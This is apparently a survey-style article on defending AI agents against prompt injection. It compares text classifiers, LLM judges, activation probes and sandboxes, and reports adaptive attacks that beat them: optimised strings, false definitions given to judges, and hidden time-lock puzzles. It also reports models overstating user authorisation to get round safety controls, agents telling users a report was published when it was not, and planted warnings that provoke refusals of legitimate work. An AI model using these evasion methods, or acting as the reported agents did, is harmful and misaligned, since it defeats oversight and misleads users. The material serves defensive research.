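Extended thinking lowered the attack success rate by about two percentage points on the two older models and made no practical difference on Mythos Preview. The difference between models was far larger, with attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeding roughly thirty times as often as attacks on Mythos Preview. Anthropic evidently found ways other than longer reasoning to make a model much more resistant.

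The setting also mattered more than the reasoning. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on and no other safeguards, 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt.

Newer models resist injections even better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These figures don't separate the effect of reasoning from that of training or other safeguards. They also don't show whether the models represent sources better or have learned to recognise more attacks. Role probes could help answer the second question, but running them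 requires access to the models' internals.

A model that is better at resisting injected instructions may not be better at judging claims of authorisation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect injections. But in Anthropic's behavioural tests, it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Monitoring of its use inside Anthropic also found rare cases in which it worked around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

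### Telling a separate judge the source

Supporters of a separate judge can reply that the judge doesn't need to work out who is speaking, because the software that fetched the stranger's email has a record of the tool that returned the text and the address it came from. The software can give the judge this record along with the user's request and ask whether the sender is allowed to give the instruction.

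This arrangement largely avoids the failures that come from long conversations. The software can put the relevant rule, the user's request and the email next to each other, so the judge doesn't have to find a rule from fifty messages earlier. The judge also has only one question to answer, and Gemma answered that kind of question well even in conversations where it had stopped following the rule entirely. If the software enforces the verdict, an agent can't reach the right conclusion and then send the file anyway. The input monitor lacked this protection because it relied on the model to act on a warning.

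A record of the source also makes imitation easier to detect. If an email is written as though it came from the user, but the software recorded it as coming from the mail tool, the contradiction is good evidence of an attack. The agent has the same information in its role tags, but it may still represent the email as user text. A judge that receives the record as part of an explicit question may be more likely to compare it with the email's text.

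The judge can also confuse roles, because it too is a language model that reads one sequence of tokens, and the software's label is just a few more tokens in that sequence. In Ye and colleagues' tests, a plain claim inside the injected text was enough to change how a model represented the source. An attacker could make a similar claim to the judge, or imitate the judge's reasoning instead of the agent's. Using a different model as the judge probably helps, since the attacker then has to mislead two models that may respond to different styles.

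The software can remove this risk by hiding the email from the judge, as in Anthropic's check on risky actions, but then the judge can't find out what the accountant actually asked for.

A perfect record of sources would not solve the problem of false criteria. A judge can know that a stranger wrote the email and still find no instruction in it to reject. If the judge examines only actions, it will see an agent that sorted the mail as the user asked. The judge also has to decide what counts as an injection, so an attacker can give it a false definition, as Wang and colleagues did when they tested AgentWatcher. An operator could add a rule that outside text may not set the criteria for the user's decisions, but the rule would need exceptions, such as when a user asks an agent to check an application against the requirements on a council's website.

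The software's record is also less detailed than the judge needs. It can show that a message came through the accountant's account, but not that the accountant wrote every sentence in it. If the accountant forwards a stranger's email, the stranger's words arrive from a trusted address. If the judge applies the label to the whole message, it gives the stranger the accountant's authority. To separate the two, it has to work out from the text who is speaking.

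## What happens when the attacker adapts to the detector?

If a judge trusts everything that arrives from the accountant's address, a stranger can try to get an email forwarded from it. Most of the tests described so far don't allow for this kind of response. The researchers chose the attacks beforehand, ran them against the defence and reported the share that succeeded. For a defence $D$ and a fixed set of attacks $A_0$, that share estimates the average

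$$\frac{1}{|A_0|}\sum_{a \in A_0} P(\text{success} \mid a, D).$$

A real attacker doesn't pick at random from $A_0$. The attacker looks for the message with the highest chance of success, out of everything anyone could write:

$$\max_{a} P(\text{success} \mid a, D).$$

The average success rate across attacks can be close to zero while the highest is close to one. An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. An attacker who learns from the failures should do better.

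A low attack success rate on a fixed test may not be due to the defence. AgentDojo comes with a standard hand-written attack, which many researchers use to test their defences. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that this attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against an undefended agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. Any detector tested with that agent would have appeared to stop almost every attack.

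### Twelve defences against a persistent attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of adaptive attacks. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. In their original evaluations, most of these had attack success rates near zero. The new attacks beat all twelve, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

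The team used automated search, reinforcement learning, a method that uses access to a model's internals, and human attackers. All four work by proposing an attack, scoring the result, keeping the best candidates and revising them. The table gives results for the automated search on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. The search could make up to 800 attempts per scenario, and the adaptive columns give the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked.

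| Defence | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, GPT-5 Mini | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 72% | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
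| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Repeating the user's request | 73% | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Of the separate detectors Protect AI, Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor, PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it as without it. The detectors slowed the attacker down. On Gemini, the median number of attempts before the first success rose from 13 with no defence to between 21 and 46. Many of the successful attacks read like ordinary office notes that presented the harmful action as company policy or a routine step. A detector that sees such text out of context can't flag it without also flagging a lot of legitimate email.

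The search received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a real attacker usually wouldn't. Ma and colleagues tested an attacker with much less information, which didn't know which defence was in place and could only count how often an attack succeeded. A language model revised the attacks over six rounds. On an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, attack success still rose from zero to 28.0% against PIGuard and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI's classifier. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, attack success against PIGuard rose only from zero to 4.6%.

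Ma and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how much the user left to outside content. When the user specified the action and all its details, attacks on the GPT-4o-mini agent got past PIGuard and succeeded 17.3% of the time. When the user left the choice of action to outside content, as with "do whatever the accountant asks", the rate was 54.2%. In such a task, an injection can pass as ordinary data because the agent has to take its action from that content. Three defences that restrict the agent's actions, including Progent, kept attack success at 11% or less for every type of task.

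Several of the twelve defences depend on the agent's own judgement. Spotlighting marks outside text to separate it from the user's request, and another defence repeats the request after the outside text. Both did little to protect Gemini. Against Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist injections, the fixed attack succeeded 5% of the time and the adaptive attack 96%.

MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the second run takes the same actions, the outside text probably caused them. On Llama 3.3, attackers succeeded in 76% of scenarios when they knew nothing about MELON and in 95% when they knew its design, so keeping the design secret would not have helped much.

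Data Sentinel is a trained form of known-answer detection, which checks whether the model can still reproduce a secret key after reading the data. Nasr and colleagues beat it by redefining the terms of the user's task, so that the model reproduced the key and then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. This attack resembles the false criteria in Liu and colleagues' tests, which also left the user's task apparently intact.

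People did better than the automated search. More than 500 took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The success rate of individual submissions was a poor measure of a defence's strength. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions worked with no defence and 23.8% worked with Prompt Guard 2, presumably because different people made different attempts.

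None of the twelve defences was a general model prompted to judge whether a text contains an injection. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had tested such a judge in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, as one of eight defences for agents built on Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B. The judge was the agent's own model, answering yes or no without reasoning. It initially caught 34% of attacks with Vicuna and 72% with Llama, while Protect AI's classifier caught 61% with both.

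The researchers then added strings that a program had optimised to both steer the agent and make the detector answer "harmless". The classifier's detection rate fell to 1% with Vicuna and 10% with Llama, and Zhan and colleagues report that most detection rates fell to nearly zero. Attack success exceeded 50% against all eight defences, although the undefended Llama agent had originally followed only 9% of the attacks. These are small, old models, and the attacker had full access to the weights of both the agent and the detector. The study shows that a judge can fail in the same way as a classifier, but not how hard it is to fool a stronger judge without access to its weights.

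### A contest to hijack an email assistant

The best direct comparison comes from a contest much like the inbox example. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated email assistant that 839 people tried to hijack in 461,640 attempts. A contestant wrote one email to a user, who then asked the assistant a fixed question or requested a summary. To succeed, the email had to be among those the assistant read, get past the defence, and make the assistant send a specified message to a specified address. The contest had four levels, and at level 4 the message had to include a profit forecast from another email in the mailbox.

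The organisers tested five defences:

- Prompt Shield, a text classifier that Microsoft uses in its products;
- TaskTracker, the activation probe that compares a model's activity before and after it reads outside data;
- a language model prompted to flag injections;
- spotlighting, which here also replaced the spaces in emails with a random string;
- all of these together.

The contest organisers set each detector to flag fewer than 5% of harmless texts, using 300 synthetic emails and the test data from TaskTracker's original study. Contestants knew which defence they faced and how it worked. After each attempt, they learned whether the assistant had read the email, whether the defence had flagged it, and whether the assistant had sent the message correctly. Failed attempts carried no penalty. Contestants couldn't see the assistant's reply, its system prompt, the exact markers used in spotlighting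 or the exact name of the tool for sending email.

The next table shows the share of teams attempting each level 4 challenge that eventually solved it, in the main phase with an assistant built on GPT-4o-mini. The average number of attempts covers all levels and counts only teams that succeeded. The false positive rates come from a later test on 1,000 real business emails from the Enron collection. The last column shows the share of attacks each detector caught when the organisers later replayed 25,323 submissions that had made an assistant use its email tool.

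| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average attempts before success | False positives, Enron emails | Attacks caught on replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 0% | 60% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | – | – | – |
| Activation probe | 44% | 159 | 4% | 76% |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 | 5% | 99% |
| All together | 17% | – | 10% | – |

The judge was the hardest single defence to beat, even though contestants knew about it. But its near-perfect replay score greatly overstates its security, because many of the replayed emails had been written against other defences or no detector at all. When teams wrote emails specifically to beat the judge, about a third eventually succeeded.

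The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifier, because it flagged none of the Enron emails while the judge flagged 5%. Lowering the classifier's threshold until it also flagged 5% would probably have caught more attacks. Teams also chose which challenges to attempt, and the number of attempts varied widely between them. The judge's average of 506 attempts has a standard deviation of 948, so a few very persistent teams account for much of that average. The organisers report a similar ranking when they include only teams that solved several challenges, which makes the judge's lead over the classifier fairly convincing. The contest did not test whether written reasoning contributed to that lead.

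Fewer than 1% of individual submissions in the main phase succeeded completely, but 60% of teams beat the classifier at level 4. A low success rate per email is little reassurance when an attacker can send hundreds for free and needs only one to work.

Evading a detector tends to make an attack less effective, however. Of the submissions a detector flagged, 19% made the assistant use the email tool, compared with 4% of the unflagged ones. An attacker has to make the request clear enough for the assistant to act on but inconspicuous enough for the detector to miss, and those goals often conflict. This is a good reason to use even an imperfect detector, at least against attackers who can't make hundreds of attempts.

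A second phase tested stronger versions of the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. None of the phase's roughly 91,000 submissions beat the full combination of defences with GPT-4o-mini. The organisers had changed many things at once, including the classifier, the judge's instructions and the assistant's own prompt, so the result doesn't show which change helped. On replayed attacks from this phase, the original classifier's recall fell to 43% and the judge's to 97%, while a version of TaskTracker using a newer model caught 99.8%.

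The emails also worked on models that contestants had never attacked. They succeeded 23% of the time when replayed against GPT-5 with high reasoning, although attacks on that model had succeeded at most 0.2% of the time on earlier agent benchmarks. Abdelnabi and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks from a catalogue of the contestants' techniques, without revising any that failed. These succeeded 18% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini but only 2% on GPT-5.2.

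### What a small filter can't read

A text classifier is usually much smaller than the model it protects, so it may miss a request written in a rare language or an encoding that the model can read. An operator can train the classifier on that language or encoding, but the attacker can switch to another, which may work as long as the model can read more languages and encodings than the classifier can.

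Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a version of this claim. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In the classic design, the solution is

$$s = x^{2^t} \bmod N,$$

where $N$ is the product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. As far as anyone knows, everyone else has to square the number $t$ times in a row, and using more computers doesn't help. An attacker can therefore lock an instruction inside a puzzle that the main model has time to solve but a faster filter doesn't.

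The puzzle also has to be invisible, since a filter could simply block anything that looks like one. A program that generates text makes many random choices between plausible next words. In the proof, the attacker's program uses the puzzle in place of those random choices, so the finished text reads like any other harmless prompt. The main model recovers the choices from the text, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. If $x'$ is a prompt from this program, $x$ is a harmless one, and $F = 1$ means that the filter flags the prompt, then for every filter that runs much faster than the model,

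$$\left|\,P(F(x') = 1) - P(F(x) = 1)\,\right| \approx 0.$$

A filter that flags 1% of harmless prompts would therefore catch only about 1% of these attacks. More training data wouldn't help, because the limit is on computation.

The theorem proves that such a model exists, not that today's models behave this way. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof is contrived, since it must look for hidden puzzles and follow the instructions it finds. They defend the result by pointing to cryptography, where attackers have sometimes exploited weaknesses that once seemed artificial. The proof also concerns users who ask for harmful content, although an injected email could carry a puzzle just as well.

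The limit applies to any filter that is much faster than the main model, including a small reasoning judge. It doesn't rule out a judge as powerful as the agent, but Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would trust such a judge more than the model it checks. The theorem covers only filters without access to the model's internals, so it doesn't apply to activation probes. Because a probe can use the main model's computation, it may have a better chance of detecting an instruction that the model has already decoded.

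In practice, hidden text seems to be only a small part of the classifiers' problem. Nasr and colleagues' automated search included encodings and other languages, but the study's published examples of successful attacks are in plain English. A bigger classifier could process that English correctly and still be unable to determine whether a company policy cited in an attack was real.

### Persuading the judge

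A judge as capable as the agent can read whatever the agent reads, but this gives the attacker another target. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a judge as a function

$$R = P_\theta(X, C),$$

where $X$ is the material to judge, $C$ is the context with the judge's instructions, and $R$ is the verdict. In a detector, the attacker writes part of $X$, and can use it to give the judge a false definition of an injection or to argue for approving the email.

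Al Masoud and colleagues screened 863 works on the security of LLM judges and reviewed 45. Attacks on the judge were one of their main categories, including a 2024 injection attack that makes a judge pick the attacker's answer from several options. Much of this research concerns judges that grade the quality of answers, but a judge that screens emails has the same weakness. Text aimed at the judge rarely succeeded in the AgentWatcher tests, but Wang and colleagues wrote those attacks by hand and didn't search for better ones.

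An operator might hope that a manipulated judge would at least seem unsure. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, tested this idea on models that sorted news articles by topic. They added a note to each article stating that editors had verified a different topic, and counted a hijack when the model chose that topic. The software raised an alarm when the model's confidence was low, that is, when

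$$1 - p_{\max} > \tau,$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the chosen label. They set the threshold $\tau$ on clean articles so that about 5% would raise an alarm.

In a test with fifteen different injected texts, confidence separated hijacked answers from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.92–0.93. But at the 5% threshold, the alarm missed 36–73% of the hijacks caused by the note on the three general language models. Normal answers usually had a top probability near 1, so the threshold could only catch answers below roughly 0.7, and one hijacked answer passed at 0.73.

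The researchers then added one sentence to the note, saying that the attacker's label was certain. On GPT-6 Luna, the original note had changed the labels of 114 out of 189 articles, and the detector missed 76 of those changes. With the extra sentence, the note changed 187 labels, and the detector missed 186 of the changes. The attacker didn't need to query the model or know the threshold. Two decision models, which return probabilities without writing text, were harder to hijack with these notes. But an automated search for better wording found texts that hijacked one on 95% of articles and the other on 78%.

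Where the operator put the defensive instructions made a large difference. A short warning not to follow instructions in the article hardly affected the stronger note on the general models. More explicit rules, with markers around the article, reduced the note's success rate on GPT-6 Luna from 100% to 33% when they came after the question, and to 3% when they were in a system message. A text that imitated the closing marker succeeded 89% of the time when the rules came after the question and 4% when they were in the system message. This suggests that the instruction hierarchy protects a judge as well as an agent, so an operator should put the judge's rules in the system message.

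None of these models was tasked with detecting injections, and the general models either had reasoning turned off or returned only probabilities. A judge used only to detect injections should be more likely to flag a note about its own verdict, but it might be no less confident when it is wrong. Yao and colleagues found that normal answers clustered near certainty, and reasoning tends to push a judge's scores even closer to certainty, as it did in Chegini and colleagues' tests.

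### Making a cautious agent refuse

An attacker sometimes wants to stop the agent from doing what the user asked. Suppose the user asks the agent to send last year's tax documents to the accountant before a deadline, and a stranger's email claims that the documents are under a legal hold. If the agent withholds the documents because of the email, the user misses the deadline. An attacker can cause the same harm with a separate detector by adding suspicious text to a legitimate document so that the detector blocks the whole document.

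Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, tested a reverse attack, which tries to make an agent refuse legitimate work, on 51 office tasks. Each task had a clean version and a version with a false compliance warning in an untrusted source, such as a document. The user's task was legitimate in both versions, so the agent should have completed both. Xiao counted a false refusal when the agent completed only the clean version.

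In one condition, the system prompt told the agent to default to caution and stop at any sign of risk. In another, each record had a label showing how far to trust its source, and the prompt told the agent to check a warning against official records or the document itself before refusing. Xiao tested this second prompt on a smaller set of 15 document tasks, shown in the last two columns.

| Model | False refusals, ordinary prompt | False refusals, cautious prompt | Tasks completed despite warning, cautious prompt | Tasks completed despite warning, source-checking prompt |
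|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% | 27% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% | 33% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% | 13% | 100% |

The cautious prompt made all three models easier to stop with a planted warning. Gemini is the clearest case, because it completed 96% of the clean tasks with either prompt, so the extra caution had almost no visible effect until a warning was planted. GPT-5.4's result is harder to interpret, because the cautious prompt also reduced the share of clean tasks it completed from 88% to 71%. In one failure, DeepSeek noticed that the warning contradicted the file's official record, which read "approved", but followed the warning anyway.

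Checking the source helped because the agent held the warning to the same standard it should apply to an instruction. When Xiao forged the trust label on the warning but left the official records unchanged, the three models refused only 0–20% of the tasks. In the logs, agents compared the warning with those records. But the experiment supplied both the labels and reliable records, which a real mailbox may not have. The benefit was smaller in a second set of 16 publishing tasks, where GPT-5.4 completed 38% with the source-checking prompt and 31% with the cautious one.

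An agent can't safely ignore every warning from an untrusted source either. Xiao included documents that did contain confidential data, with an unverified note pointing this out. In seven publishing tasks of this kind, GPT-5.4's leaks rose from two with the ordinary prompt to three with the source-checking prompt, while Gemini's fell from four to one. Seven tasks are too few to show whether source-checking makes leaks more or less likely. A stranger's warning that someone has taken over the accountant's email account might be an attack or might be true, and the agent can't tell which from the wording alone.

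## Do the two together catch what each misses?

An attacker will find it harder to get an email past both a text classifier and a reasoning judge than past either one alone, provided the two fail on different emails. If they miss the same attacks, the second detector uses more compute but adds little protection.

Take a classifier with 90% recall and a judge with 85%, each with a false positive rate of 5%. Suppose their errors are independent, so that a mistake by the classifier makes a mistake by the judge neither more nor less likely. The operator can block an email only when both detectors flag it, or whenever either does. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ for recall and $f_1$ and $f_2$ for the false positive rates, requiring both gives

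$$r_1 r_2 = 0.90 \times 0.85 = 76.5\%, \qquad f_1 f_2 = 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.25\%,$$

and accepting either gives

$$1-(1-r_1)(1-r_2) = 98.5\%, \qquad 1-(1-f_1)(1-f_2) = 9.75\%.$$

Requiring both methods to flag an email misses almost a quarter of the attacks but cuts false alarms to a twentieth of what one method produces alone. Accepting a flag from either method misses only 1.5% of attacks but nearly doubles the false alarms. If one email in a thousand contains an injection, about 23% of alarms are real under the first rule and 1% under the second. The email contest showed a similar trade-off. All the defences together were the hardest to beat, but they also flagged 10% of ordinary business emails.

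Comparing the pair's 98.5% with the classifier's 90% isn't quite fair, because the pair also flags more harmless emails. The operator could lower the classifier's threshold until it too flagged 9.75% of harmless emails, and it would then catch more attacks without the judge. The judge is worth adding only if the pair catches more attacks than the classifier does at that threshold.

### When the errors overlap

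The next table uses the same two detectors but varies how many of the classifier's errors the judge repeats, both missed attacks and false alarms.

| Errors the judge repeats | Recall, both must flag | False positives, both must flag | Recall, either flags | False positives, either flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many as chance predicts | 76.5% | 0.25% | 98.5% | 9.75% |
| Half | 80% | 2.5% | 95% | 7.5% |
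| All | 85% | 5% | 90% | 5% |

In the last row, combining the two detectors works no better than using one. Accepting either flag gives the same results as the classifier alone, and requiring both gives the same results as the judge alone.

Some overlap is likely because some attacks are harder than others. Suppose 80% of attacks are blatant and both detectors catch all of them, while the other 20% read like ordinary office mail. The classifier catches half of these harder attacks and the judge a quarter, with independent errors within that group. Their overall recalls are still 90% and 85%. But together they miss

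$$0.20 \times 0.50 \times 0.75 = 7.5\%$$

of all attacks, five times the 1.5% in the first calculation. Accepting either flag now catches 92.5%, which is a small improvement on the classifier alone.

Detectors that receive different information should share fewer errors. Combining a text classifier with a judge should therefore work better if the judge also gets the user's request and a record of the sender than if it reads only the email. Adding more judges with the same prompt is less promising, and most of the combinations GovTech tried did no better than their best member.

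### Sending only flagged text to the judge

An operator can avoid running a slow judge on every email by putting the classifier first and passing on only what it flags. If the classifier takes $t_1$ seconds per email, the judge takes $t_2$, and the classifier passes on a fraction $p$, the average time is

$$t_1 + p\,t_2 = 0.04 + 0.05 \times 1.5 = 0.115 \text{ seconds}$$

when 5% of emails go to the judge. These times are realistic. Prompt Guard 2 took 0.04 seconds per prompt in GovTech's test, and OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* gives a median of 1.48 seconds for its default judge, GPT-4.1 mini. Fifty emails would take about six seconds on average, compared with 75 seconds if the judge read them all one after another.

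This gives the same result as requiring both flags but takes less compute, because the judge checks only the inputs that the classifier flags. The judge can overrule a false alarm, but it can't catch an attack that the classifier missed. With the recalls above, the system catches 76.5% of attacks if errors are independent. Even a perfect judge could not raise that above 90%, the classifier's recall.

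When a judge reviews only what a classifier flags, the pair catches few attacks if the classifier is weak. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 16% of the attacks in GovTech's test, so even a perfect judge placed behind it would have caught at most 16%.

The first stage should therefore flag too much. Suppose a lower threshold raised the classifier's recall to 98% and its false positive rate to 20%. The average time would rise to 0.34 seconds. If errors were still independent, the system would catch 83.3% of attacks and block 1% of harmless emails. The 1% is probably too low, because the harmless emails that reach the judge are the ones that most resemble attacks. Perplexity's proposal to send uncertain cases to the second stage, rather than flagged ones, could also catch attacks that score just below the threshold.

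Anthropic tuned the fast filter in its check on agent actions to block too much. Adding a reasoning stage cut false positives from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the miss rate on 52 real overreaching actions from 6.6% to 17%. In these cases, the agent went beyond what its user wanted on its own initiative, not because of an injection. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action.

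### LlamaFirewall

Meta's LlamaFirewall uses the other rule, in which either detector can stop the agent. It pairs Prompt Guard 2 with AlignmentCheck, a general model that reasons about whether the agent is still working on the user's task. In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) describe AlignmentCheck as still experimental.

Prompt Guard 2 reads text on its way to the agent, while Meta's AlignmentCheck compares the record of the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's stated objective. In the inbox example, a polite request for the tax file is benign under Prompt Guard 2's narrow definition. AlignmentCheck may still catch the attack later, when an agent that should be writing a summary prepares to forward a file.

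Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* describes a similar case. A travel agent reads a review page with a hidden instruction to send the user's chat history to an outside site. If Prompt Guard 2 detects the instruction, the software drops the page. If it doesn't, AlignmentCheck should detect that the agent has switched from planning the trip to summarising the chat, and stop the agent before it sends anything.

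Meta tested the two together on AgentDojo. *Meta AI Open-Sources LlamaFirewall* (The Daily Pac, 2025) reports the attack figures below, and *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) gives the undefended agent's usefulness score, the share of tasks it completed.

| Defence | Attack success | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.5% | Minimal loss |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | – |
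| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

These numbers allow a rough test of whether the two detectors' misses are independent. Prompt Guard 2 let through 43% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and AlignmentCheck let through 16%. If their misses were independent, attack success with both would be about 1.2%. If AlignmentCheck missed only attacks that Prompt Guard 2 also missed, it would be 2.9%. The actual rate was 1.75%, which is closer to the independent estimate. Prompt Guard 2 stopped 57% of the otherwise successful attacks, and about 40% of those that got past AlignmentCheck.

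AlignmentCheck provided most of the protection, though, and the classifier added about one percentage point. With both in place, the share of tasks the agent completed fell by five percentage points, roughly a tenth of what it had been completing. False alarms probably account for some of that drop. DeepLearning.AI's article *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks on a private dataset at a 2.5% false positive rate.

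### What later tests of LlamaFirewall found

Later evidence is less favourable. Vaughan points out that Meta measured the 1.75% against attacks that didn't adapt to the defence. Kantarcioglu (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Proxy*, found that adaptive attacks made AlignmentCheck miss far more and still got through when Prompt Guard 2 was added. Combining four monitors from different vendors cut evasion to 3.5%, but the monitors still missed some of the same attacks.

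False alarms may also be a bigger problem than Meta's figures indicate. A May 2026 entry on Wizwand's leaderboard *Malicious activity detection on AgentDojo* gives LlamaFirewall 97.4% recall and 63.8% precision. It caught 37 attacks and raised 21 false alarms, on about 38% of the harmless cases. The sample is small and a leaderboard entry is weak evidence, but high recall with many false alarms is what one would expect when either detector can raise the alarm.

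Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested LlamaFirewall's classifier without AlignmentCheck on three AgentDojo banking tasks. The classifier passed all 26 tool results it scanned, including eight that contained injected text. The agent made unauthorised transfers in four of the six attacked runs, as it had with no scanner. AlignmentCheck would have had to stop all of these attacks by itself, so on this small set the two together could have detected no more than AlignmentCheck alone.

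Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) got perfect security on AgentDojo and three other public benchmarks with a simple filter between the agent and its tools, and they criticise such benchmarks for weak attacks and flawed measures of success. Singh and Srinivasa found a flawed measure in an AgentDojo banking task where the attacker wants the agent to put private information in the description of a payment. A programming error makes the benchmark count any transfer to the attacker as a success, whatever the description contains. Meta's figures are still useful for comparing the four configurations, but they are a poor guide to how often a determined attacker would succeed.

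### Fooling one detector but not the other

In September 2026, Wen, Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether two detectors fail independently under attack (*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*). They compared Protect AI's text classifier with an activation probe on Qwen3-4B, which was playing a customer service agent. The attacks were in users' messages, not in tool results.

To place the probe, they looked for the layer where the model's internal activity controls whether it obeys an attack. In runs where the model had obeyed, they replaced its activation vector at one layer with the average vector from runs where it had resisted. This had little effect in the first half of the model's 36 layers, but at layer 24 it made the model resist in about nine cases out of ten. A probe on that layer separated attacks from harmless questions that used similar vocabulary with an AUROC of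 0.993, compared with 0.709 for the text classifier.

Wen and colleagues then gave an attacker full access to the model. A program searched for a string that would lower the probe's score while the model still obeyed the attack. At a 5% false positive rate, the string cut the probe's recall from 1.00 to 0.48 but the text classifier's only from 0.625 to 0.600. The string evidently exploited something specific to the probe and didn't make the text look much more innocent.

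They didn't measure the two detectors together, but the separate recalls set limits on what a combination could have caught after the attack.

| Rule | Lowest possible recall | If errors were independent | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either flags | 60% | 79% | 100% |
| Both must flag | 7.5% | 28.5% | 47.5% |

The benefit of using two detectors depends heavily on the rule for combining them. If either can block an email, an attacker who has beaten the probe still has to beat the classifier, but if both must agree to block it, beating the probe is enough. Beating the probe is also enough in a staged system that runs the probe first. After this attack, such a system would have sent fewer than half of the injections to the second stage.

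The attacker in this experiment targeted only one detector. An attacker who knew about both could search for a string that lowered both scores, which should be harder but may well be possible. The text classifier was also weak, missing more than a third of the attacks before anyone tried to evade detection. Wen and colleagues recommend the probe as an additional signal that takes little compute, not as a defence on its own.

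### A scanner, a judge and a sandbox

Singh and Srinivasa (November 2026) mainly studied what happens when an operator combines detection with hard limits. One of their experiments used a coding agent built on a local Gemma model, with six attack tasks and two ordinary tasks, each run twice in five configurations.

The detection came from SafeAgents, which checks each tool call the agent proposes. A scanner with fixed checks blocks calls with serious findings, sends those with lesser findings to a judge, and lets the rest through. The hard limits came from OpenShell, a sandbox that blocks network access and restricts which files the agent can change. In the last configuration, a separate program outside the sandbox sent the web requests that SafeAgents had let through, so the agent could still upload reports.

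| Configuration | Attack runs that did harm | Attack runs left unscored | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 10 of 12 | 0 | 4 of 4 |
| SafeAgents | 4 of 8 | 4 | 4 of 4 |
| OpenShell | 0 of 12 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| Both | 0 of 9 | 3 | 2 of 4 |
| Both, with outside program | 2 of 7 | 5 | 4 of 4 |

The unscored runs are those in which the judge failed to return a verdict. It received 18 calls and returned a verdict on six. On the other 12, it reached its 256-token limit before finishing, much as Qwen did in Delaunay's test. The software blocked those calls by default, but Singh and Srinivasa didn't count those blocks as the judge's. When they replayed all 18 calls with a limit of 2,048 tokens, the judge's verdict was to block every one. The replay didn't test how the judge would treat harmless calls.

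In the most instructive failure, an injected instruction told the agent to include an encoded copy of a file of secrets in a status report to an approved service. The scanner found nothing suspicious, so it didn't call the judge, and a longer allowance wouldn't have helped. SafeAgents on its own let the secrets out in both runs. The sandbox blocked both the secrets and the report that the user wanted. With the outside program, both went through again.

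The sandbox did catch actions that SafeAgents missed. In another task, the agent tried to change a protected file by writing to it under a different name, which SafeAgents allowed and the sandbox prevented. But the sandbox prevented this on its own, and adding SafeAgents to it did not visibly reduce harm. The scanner and judge could have reduced harm in the last configuration, where the agent had a way out of the sandbox, but at least two attacks succeeded there.

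Singh and Srinivasa then checked the content of the outgoing report as well as its destination. Their first version accepted only a few exact texts. It blocked both attacks, but also both legitimate reports, because the agent had written a line break in a slightly different form. After each refusal, the agent told the user that it had published the report. A second version tolerated formatting differences and let both legitimate reports through while still blocking both attacks.

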